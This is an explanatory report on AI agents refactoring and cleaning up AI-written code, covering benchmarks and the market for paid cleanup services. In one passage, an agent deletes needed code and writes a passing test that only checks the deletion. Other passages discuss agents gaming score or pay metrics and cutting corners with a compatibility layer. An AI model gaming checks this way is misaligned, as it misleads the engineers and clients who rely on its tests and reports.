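Agents do a lot of refactoring in open-source projects, but little of it seems aimed at removing duplication. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits. A detection program compared the code before and after each commit and found 51,412 refactorings of 103 possible kinds.

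Horikawa and colleagues count 26.1% of the commits as deliberate refactoring. That is probably too high, because they count any commit that contains a refactoring and has one of 87 phrases in its message, including forms of "add", "fix" and "change". A commit called "Add login page" would count if the agent had also renamed a variable.

The most common operation in this group was renaming a variable (7.6% of refactorings), followed by changing a variable's type (6.8%). Horikawa and colleagues then used a language model to classify the purpose of each commit, and compared the results with an older survey of developers at Microsoft.

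| Purpose of refactoring | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reusing code | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

The comparison is loose because one column comes from commit messages and the other from survey responses. Maintainability was also a catch-all category, so a merge of two clones that an agent described as making the code "easier to maintain" may be counted in the first row. Even so, 1.1% is very low for the job Slopfix most needs its agents to do.

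The measured benefits were small. DesigniteJava, a program that detects signs of poor design, found a median change of zero in their number after these commits. Refactorings that altered both a function's interface and its contents shortened the affected classes (the units that make up Java code) by a median of about 15 lines. Some of those lines had only moved. When an agent split part of a class into a new one, the original shrank by a median of 87.5 lines, but much of that code moved to the new class.

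One explanation, repeated in *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), is that models given no concrete goals default to their own standards for clean code. Renaming variables is also safe, because a correct rename can't break the program and the agent can still describe it as an improvement.

### Following a plan and choosing one

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Slopfix's division of labour. It tests agents on 100 large refactorings that human developers carried out in open-source projects in six programming languages, changing an average of 2,605 lines in 92 files. An agent received each project as it was before the refactoring, along with either a detailed description of the refactoring (about 1,900 characters) or a short one that named a problem area (about 38 characters).

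They checked each result in two ways. The project's own tests, about 1,640 on average, showed whether it still worked. A set of about 81 rules per task checked whether the patterns that the human developer had removed were gone and the new ones were in place. The score combines the two:

score = share of rules satisfied, or 0 if the tests reveal a regression

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% on average with detailed instructions. It scored 7.9% with the short description, and no other model did better. That score rose to 15.1% when GPT-5.2 planned first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the human solution picked the one closest to it.

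This gap supports the claim that people should decide what to change, though it exaggerates how badly agents choose. Thillen and colleagues measured how closely agents matched one developer's decision, so an agent that made a different but equally good improvement would score close to zero. But many of the failures they examined were not good alternatives. In one, the agent added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of references, which left the project with more code than before. In another, it focused on a misspelled class name and ignored the rest of the problem.

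Even a detailed plan didn't guarantee a working program. GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing in 76% of the instructed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 43%. Sonnet tended to make changes with search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, while GPT-5.2 edited one place at a time. GPT-5.2 cost more, at $5.17 per task against $3.46 for Sonnet.

Ordinary refactoring does little to shorten a program. The average human solution removed 1,415 lines and added 1,190, for a net cut of 225. At that rate, Slopfix would need about 289 large refactorings to remove 65,000 lines. GPT-5.2 could carry them out for roughly $1,500, but three engineers would have to plan and check them all in a week. Slopfix would probably cut more per change, because the developers in this sample weren't trying to save lines and a badly bloated program has more to remove. Still, the estimate suggests that the engineers'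 time would limit a cleanup much sooner than the cost of the AI would.

Agents also tend to stop before they finish. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 170 refactorings in seven languages, each with a precise description rewritten by experts. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 41.2%. It completed only 21.8% in a simpler agent program, so the software around the model mattered about as much as the choice of model.

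The most common failure was changing too few files. About a tenth of the human solutions changed more than 20 files, while the two models that Shi and colleagues examined most closely rarely changed more than ten. The models usually found the central files but neglected other code that depended on them. In a cleanup, that mistake leaves much of the duplication in place. If an agent writes one shared date formatter but uses it to replace only five of the fourteen old ones, the project still has ten formatters, including the new one.

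### Newer models

These models are now old, and two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer ones with very different results. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 60 programs or parts of programs. The task was to make the code faster without changing what it did. When the agents edited the existing code, they preserved its behaviour in 86.5% of runs.

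In the full RepoClean test, by contrast, no model completed a quarter of the jobs. Yuan and colleagues took current versions of 34 popular Python projects and put back code that the maintainers had deleted over the years, alongside the code that had replaced it. They kept the 200 cases in which the old code made tests fail. An agent had an hour to find the obsolete code, which averaged 257 lines across 16 files, and could not see the tests used to grade it.

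| Model | Jobs with every test passing | Obsolete lines deleted | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% | 293 |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% | 201 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% | 158 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% | 120 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 148 |

The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. An agent asked to make a program faster can choose a small, safe edit, and most of Wang and colleagues' agents did roughly that. Only 17.8% of the runs that edited existing code both preserved its behaviour and made it measurably faster. In RepoClean, by contrast, the agent had to find particular lines scattered across a repository.

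Paying by the deleted line can reward work that leaves tests failing. If the obsolete lines were a Slopfix target, Astra would earn about $7,600 of the $10,000 for deleting 76% of them (middle column), although more than three quarters of its jobs ended with some tests still failing.

Most failures came from leaving obsolete code in place or not fully repairing the damage it caused. Agents broke a previously passing test file in only 115 of the 1,400 runs, or about 8%. Removing 65,000 lines in pieces of this size would take Slopfix's agents about 253 pieces, and at the same rate about 21 of them would break something. The true rate in RepoClean may have been higher, because more than half of the test files weren't passing at the start and so couldn't reveal new damage. Engineers who run good tests after every piece would catch many of these faults, but RepoClean's agents didn't have that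 advantage.

An agent's own tests are a poor substitute. In one run, Kimi K3 deleted a method (a function that belongs to a class) that the current program still needed, then wrote a passing test that checked only that the method was gone. The same-tool objection is strongest here, because an agent that misunderstands the code can make the same mistake in both the change and the test.

On the 40-task subset, telling the agents which files contained obsolete code raised GPT-6.1 Sol from six completed tasks to eleven but lowered DeepSeek's model from eight to seven. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results suggest that finding the right file is only part of the difficulty.

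RepoClean is artificial, which probably makes it easier than a real cleanup. Its obsolete code causes failures that the agent can trace, whereas most bloat works fine. Yuan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5.5, which they didn't test, has a reported success rate of 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks. Skill at fixing bugs and adding features therefore doesn't reliably predict skill at cleanup. Neither autumn study includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

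### Documented cleanups

A benchmark task is much smaller than a week's work on a whole program. Trivedi and Schmitt had agents do something closer to Slopfix's service when they prepared the clean versions of three public codebases for an experiment. The agents first got each project and its tests running. They then worked through a list of warnings from SonarSource's code checker, one part of the project at a time, and reran the tests after each part.

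| Project | Lines before | Lines after | Warnings before | Warnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-bcel | 54,800 | 55,100 | 2,711 | 694 |
| genie | 116,700 | 118,800 | 1,262 | 152 |
| ckan | 132,100 | 133,400 | 3,632 | 1,006 |

The agents removed 72% to 88% of the warnings from three large projects, all of which passed their tests afterwards. They deleted dead branches and commented-out code and split up some enormous functions, but declined to change a handful of the largest. Complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9%, because splitting a complicated function spreads its complexity over several smaller ones. Under Slopfix's payment rule, the work would have earned nothing because every project ended up longer.

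The result is weak evidence of how far the agents could have shortened the code, because nobody asked them to shorten it. The same checker also listed the faults and measured success, so an agent that works through its warnings will leave fewer of them.

Saplin's media player remains the closest published parallel to Slopfix's example. Its code shrank by 31.7% over a long weekend. Nearly all of the reduction came from the part written in Dart, which went from 15,859 lines to 9,924, a 37% cut. Saplin knew the product, directed the agent and judged the result, then ran the smaller app on a simulated Android phone and a Linux computer. A client's program would take longer, because Slopfix's engineers have to learn what it is for before they can judge what it needs.

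GitHub divides the work similarly on a smaller scale. Its *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent that looks for dead code in a Go project every day. The agent removes a function that nothing calls any more, then checks that the program still builds and passes its tests. An engineer decides whether to accept the deletion. Because the agent runs daily, whoever removed the last call probably still remembers why, whereas six months later the engineer would have to work out the reason. A project that did this from the start might never need a week of cleanup for dead code, but clones would still accumulate because each of them has callers.

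Accounts like these can't show how often cleanups fail, because an owner whose weekend of deletions broke the app has little reason to write about it, and a consultancy has even less. GitHub and SonarSource also sell tools to the programmers who read their reports. The cases show that agents can clean up real programs with tests still passing, but the benchmarks are a better guide to the failure rate because they count every attempt.

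### Refactoring or rewriting

An owner could also have an agent rewrite the whole program. Rewriting from a description is risky when a vibe-coded product has never had a complete description, but the agent can use the old program as its reference. Two of the benchmarks tested this approach, and refactoring did better than rewriting in both.

Half of Wang and colleagues' tasks required the agent to rewrite code in another language, usually to make it faster. Their totals imply that agents preserved the behaviour in about 57% of these runs, compared with 86.5% when they edited the existing code. Agents also did much worse on larger code, succeeding with 65.0% of modules (median 186 lines) but only 32.6% of packages (median 1,420 lines). Slopfix's example program is about 70 times as long as the median package.

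Hong and colleagues set much larger tasks. They gave agents 6 to 30 hours to move a complete project to another language, framework, platform or build system. The projects ranged from 800 to 358,000 lines. Across eight models, only 28 of the 520 runs produced a version that passed every check and a further inspection. Of the 182 runs that involved rewriting a project in another language, 4 did.

Of the 340 runs that completed the move, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. In one project, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one. They failed it because the address of the original site's front page ended in `/#/` and the new one's ended in `/`. Visitors who typed in the address wouldn't have noticed the difference, but it would have broken every bookmark and shared link.

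Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, cost about $75 per attempt and succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, or $300 per successful migration. At that price, an owner could afford many failed attempts, but would need a way to tell the good version from the bad ones. Hong and colleagues used thousands of recorded checks per project to do this.

Both studies probably overstate the difficulty of an ordinary rewrite, because an owner can usually keep the same language and framework. They also require identical behaviour, while many owners would gladly give up a few features. A rewrite makes more sense if the program is small, or if its owner no longer wants most of what it does.

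For a larger product with paying users, refactoring has an advantage that success rates don't measure. If engineers clean up the code in small steps and run out of time on Wednesday, the client still has a working, somewhat shorter program, whereas an unfinished rewrite is usually worthless.

### Using agents to find the damage

Hong and colleagues also found that agents are good at finding behavior that a rewrite has changed. Once a rewritten program had passed all the recorded checks, they gave the old and new versions to six more agents. Each had an hour to find an input on which the two behaved differently, and had to supply a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version, with the same result when the test ran again.

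The agents found a real difference between the original and rewritten versions of 60 of the 88 programs that reached this stage, typically within 17 minutes. In one, the original accepted a comma as the decimal point in a time, such as `21:59:43,10`, while the rewrite treated the same text as ordinary words. None of the recorded checks covered that case.

The same-tool objection is much weaker here. Nobody has to trust the inspecting agent's judgement, because a computer can run the test on both versions. But a program that passes all six agents' inspections may still have faults that none of them looked for.

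A Slopfix client could do the same at the handover, since the repository's history normally still contains the old version. Running six agents for an hour each would cost very little compared with the fee, and any regression they found on the first day would fall within the two-week warranty.

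## The market for cleaning up AI-written code

People were offering paid repairs to AI-written programs well before Slopfix opened. In September 2025, 404 Media reported on a screenshot, shared as a joke on LinkedIn, of several people who advertised themselves as "vibe coding cleanup specialists". The reporter couldn't confirm that any of them earned money this way.

Gizmodo's *After AI Led to Layoffs, Coders Are Being Hired to Fix ‘Vibe-Coded’* quotes two others who said they had work. Hamid Siddiqi, who sells cleanups on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, started in late 2023 and had 15 to 20 regular clients. They brought him slow code, inconsistent screens, and features that worked but felt clumsy. Swatantra Sohni said most vibe coders were product managers, salespeople or small business owners, and that their programs were better for showing an idea than for running a business. Fixing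 a clumsy screen doesn't necessarily shorten a program, so these clients were mostly buying something other than the code reduction Slopfix sells.

Much of the other coverage treated code as a small part of a larger story. Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* described freelancers who repair AI-generated art, writing and code, and began with an illustrator who fixes logos. HRTech Edge's *Upwork Report Shows Surge in “Human Oversight” Hiring as Companies Fight AI* listed translation, quality assurance and project management as the jobs in demand. The San Antonio Observer called AI cleanup an industry of its own, but the 250% jump in demand it cited from Fiverr was for niche work such as watercolour illustrations for children's books, where clients want original work by a person rather than repairs to AI output.

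By 15 May 2026, a week before Mims reported the "vibe slop" warning, enough agencies were cleaning up AI-written code for one of them, LITSLINK, to publish a ranking. *Top Vibe Coding Cleanup Service Companies in the US* (2026) covers ten companies and lists LITSLINK first.

### How much of the demand is for code

A Guardian report in September 2026 made the trade look large. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, The Guardian obtained internal data from the marketplace Freelancer.com showing that listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87%, to 10,760 worldwide, between August 2025 and June 2026. If 10,760 is the total for those eleven months, the average is about 980 a month.

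Freelancer.com counted listings tagged with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". The count could include a listing from a company that wants its customer-service chatbot to stop inventing refund policies, and it would miss one from an owner who writes only that the checkout page keeps crashing. People have also become more likely to use these phrases, which would raise the count even if the amount of repair work stayed the same.

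Most of the listings probably have nothing to do with code. Graphic design was the largest category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. If software is a single category, it came fifth at best and can account for at most a fifth of the total, or roughly 200 listings a month. (Freelancer.com may split programming into several categories, in which case the total for code could be higher.)

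InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Guardian report, gives the only growth figure specific to software. Listings for fixing AI-made software and websites have increased 8.3-fold since 2023, slightly more than the 7.9-fold rise for images and video. InternetUA doesn't name the marketplace or say how many listings there were in 2023. The number was probably low, because few people had AI-written programs to repair then. An increase from 12 listings a month to 100, for example, would be 8.3-fold.

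Two other marketplaces also reported growth to The Guardian. Jobs fixing AI output rose 70% in a year on Upwork, and searches for "AI cleanup" on Fiverr grew more than 20-fold from 2023 to 2026. Search Engine Journal warns that the three marketplaces' figures can't be compared directly, because they measure listings, jobs and searches respectively. None of the figures shows how many clients paid or how much.

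Cleanup work is growing while the rest of the freelance market shrinks, and AI has so far removed far more small freelance jobs than it has created in repairs. The research firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. That is about 200 times the number of cleanup listings on Freelancer.com. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that postings fell in 11 of Vollna's 12 categories, including a 27% drop in IT and networking. In the first half of 2026, postings fell a further 19.1% overall and 29.3% for entry-level work.

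Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* says that vibe coding has not replaced the hiring of freelancers for web design and development. That could be true even if the number of jobs is falling, since a skill can stay near the top of the rankings while the whole market shrinks. Upwork also has an interest in reassuring freelancers.

The cheapest jobs are disappearing fastest. Upwork's managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Upwork (2026) reports that by the third quarter, the average contract value had risen 9% in a year and the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more had risen 7%. A $10,000 cleanup is at least well above the size of contract that AI was hurting.

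Marketplace data also miss the cleanups that agencies get through their own websites, and the many fixes that employees make to bad AI output without anyone posting a job. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to colleagues.

### Clients who underestimate the work

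Freelancers told The Guardian that clients expect repairs to be quick and cheap, but that the work can take as long as starting again. One client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, declined.

If each of the 15 pictures took 15 minutes, as the client assumed, the job would take under four hours and pay a generous $133 an hour. But Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck, removing extra fingers and a second left foot. At that pace, Van Linda would have earned between $11 and $17 an hour, and the client's estimate would have been too low by a factor of about ten. That mistake is easy to make when a picture looks nearly finished.

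A vibe-coded program can look even more finished because it runs, so its owner may reasonably assume that only a few details are wrong. Matt Barrie, Freelancer.com's chief executive, says cleanup clients are often small companies and entrepreneurs who made a first version with AI and then hit problems they couldn't solve. These clients are poorly equipped to estimate how many hours a cleanup will take. Slopfix's free analysis partly solves this problem. McConnell turns some jobs away, and has told a client that the work was "'too' slop" to fix.

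### What a cleanup costs

Prices vary so widely partly because the services differ. The table includes one estimate of what a full repair should cost, from Rentier Digital's *Vibe Code Rescue Is the Next Goldrush*, a sceptical April 2026 blog post.

| Service | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| The unrelated service called slopfix | Usually $30–$100 per project | Repairs to a vibe-coded app |
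| Agencies in LITSLINK's ranking | $25–$99 an hour | Programmers' time |
| Slopfix | $10,000 if it hits the target | A week of cutting by three engineers, guardrails and a short warranty |
| Full rescue by a freelancer, as estimated by Rentier Digital | At least $10,000–$15,000 | An audit, partial refactoring, tests, safer handling of passwords and a reliable way to release new versions |

At the agencies' rates, $100 buys between one and four hours of work, which is enough to fix a broken button but not to merge hundreds of clones. Three engineers working 40 hours each would cost between $3,000 and $11,880 a week, so Slopfix's $10,000 fee is in the upper part of that range. LITSLINK competes with the other nine companies, so it is a reliable source only for its own rates.

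Slopfix differs from other cleanup services by promising a shorter program. Triple Minds' *Vibe Coding Cleanup Services* advertises an audit within 48 hours. Its two sample problems are a login check copied into 14 places and a security hole that would let an attacker send commands to the database. Slopfix's method would remove the copies but could easily leave the security hole.

It is unclear whether any competitor has adopted Slopfix's pricing since July 2026. Agencies were still seeking clients for cleanup work in the autumn. *Vibe Code Cleanup*, Nowakowski's guide for the agency Monterail, updated on 25 September, describes the work as security fixes, performance repairs and structural improvements. An agency that sells these services has little reason to charge per deleted line, because a security fix often adds lines.

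Clients may also have become less willing to pay for expertise. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) measured how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted demand for them on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, profiles became less important and hourly rates more so. Slopfix charges $10,000 a week largely for its engineers' judgement, so a shift like this would make its service harder to sell.

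Rentier Digital's main objection is that the people who need their code repaired can't afford it. A founder who built an app with a tool such as Lovable, which generates applications from a description, typically had a total budget under $2,000. If the app succeeds, the founder can raise money and hire a chief technology officer, or have an AI agent build a second version. Very few owners would then pay five figures to repair the first version.

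The post gives no data for the $2,000, and it promotes its author's book and rival services, including installing guardrails for $3,000 to $5,000 plus a monthly fee. Still, it describes Slopfix's likeliest client fairly well, as somebody whose vibe-coded program already earns money and is too complicated to describe from scratch. There may not be many such clients, but Slopfix needs only about 48 a year, so a market too small for most of the consultants on LinkedIn could still keep three engineers busy.

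Rentier Digital also takes the lack of published case studies as a sign that nobody is getting paid. Its author bets that by April 2027, LinkedIn profiles offering such rescues will outnumber verifiably profitable public case studies by at least ten to one. That bet would be safe in almost any trade. Plumbers get paid, for example, but those who advertise outnumber those who publish their profits on a job by far more than ten to one.

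### Tools that do the work for less

An owner can also clean up a program with the coding agent that wrote it. The developer Ryan X. Charles (2025) argues that the tool that made the slop under deadline pressure can remove it once somebody has the time and discipline to direct it. Slopfix's weekly fee would pay for 50 months of a $200-a-month subscription. The hard part for the owner is knowing what to ask for, and free tools such as aislop, clawpatch and Desloppify are meant to help with that.

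Desloppify, published by a programmer under the name peteromallet, gives the agent a list of problems and a score to improve. The owner pastes a prompt into the agent, which installs the program and starts a loop:

1. Detectors scan the code for dead functions, duplication, excessive complexity and missing tests.
2. A language model reviews what detectors can't measure, such as whether names are clear and whether the program handles errors consistently.
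3. The agent or the owner groups related problems and puts them in order.
4. The agent asks for the next item, fixes it and marks it as resolved, then repeats this until the queue is empty.
5. A new scan checks the fixes and looks for problems they caused.

In Slopfix's example of fourteen date formatters, Desloppify's first scan should flag at least those with similar text. The agent could then group them as one problem and replace them together, so it would be less likely to merge five and leave the rest. Desloppify saves its list in the project's folder, so the next session can continue where the last one stopped.

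The agent is instructed to raise the score as high as possible, which creates the same danger as paying by the deleted line. Desloppify partly guards against this by keeping a second, stricter score, which is the one the agent has to raise. An agent can mark a problem as one it won't fix, but the problem still counts against the stricter score. A later review can also lower the score if it finds something new. These rules stop an agent from just dismissing the list, but they can't ensure that its fixes are good, because a language model also judges the parts of the score that need judgement.

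A high score also doesn't guarantee a short program, as Trivedi and Schmitt's cleanups showed. The owner still needs an inventory to test the result against.

Waiting is the cheapest substitute if the program is stable. Suppose that in a year an agent could do the whole cleanup for $500. Waiting would save $9,500, so it would be the better choice if the bloat costs the owner less than about $790 a month. A company whose customers are leaving because every update breaks something can't wait that long.

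### Whether the trade will last

If Slopfix is like the consultancies that cleaned up code outsourced offshore, as Tom's Hardware suggests, it can expect steady work for years. Siddiqi's experience offers some support, because coding models improved enormously between late 2023 and September 2025 without putting Siddiqi out of business. Better models also let more people build programs and attempt more ambitious ones, some of which will go wrong.

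But cleanup firms, unlike the consultancies that untangled outsourced code, have to compete with a cheap tool that can do the same work and keeps improving. Rentier Digital repeats a commenter's prediction that by 2027 his grandmother will be able to clean up her own code. The freelancers in The Guardian's report disagree about how long cleanup work will last in their own fields. Kym Dunbar, a writer and editor, expects the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years, and a graphic designer named Lisa expects work on logos and packaging to go within a year or two. McConnell thinks AI will still need to be "babysat". None of them was talking about code, where a hidden mistake can do much more harm than a visible error in an image.

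Both forecasts depend on two quantities that are moving in opposite directions:

paid cleanups = programs in trouble × share of owners who hire a person

If the number of programs that need cleanup doubles in a year while the share of owners who hire someone falls from 10% to 4%, the number of paid cleanups falls by 20%. If the share falls only to 6%, it rises by 20%. Job listings can't show how much the number of programs and the share of owners who hire have each changed, because many owners who fix a program with an agent never post a job.

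The marketplaces process the payments, so they could supply better figures, ideally the number of code cleanups that clients paid for each quarter and the median price. Upwork already publishes what clients spend on freelancers with AI skills, which was $112 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. Researchers could then compare the number of paid cleanups with how often agents succeed alone. The best model that Yuan and colleagues tested finished 23% of its cleanup jobs with every test passing. If that rises to 90% and clients still pay for as many cleanups, they are buying judgement or accountability that better models don't replace. But if paid cleanups fall as the success rate rises, demand for Slopfix's engineers will last a few years at most.
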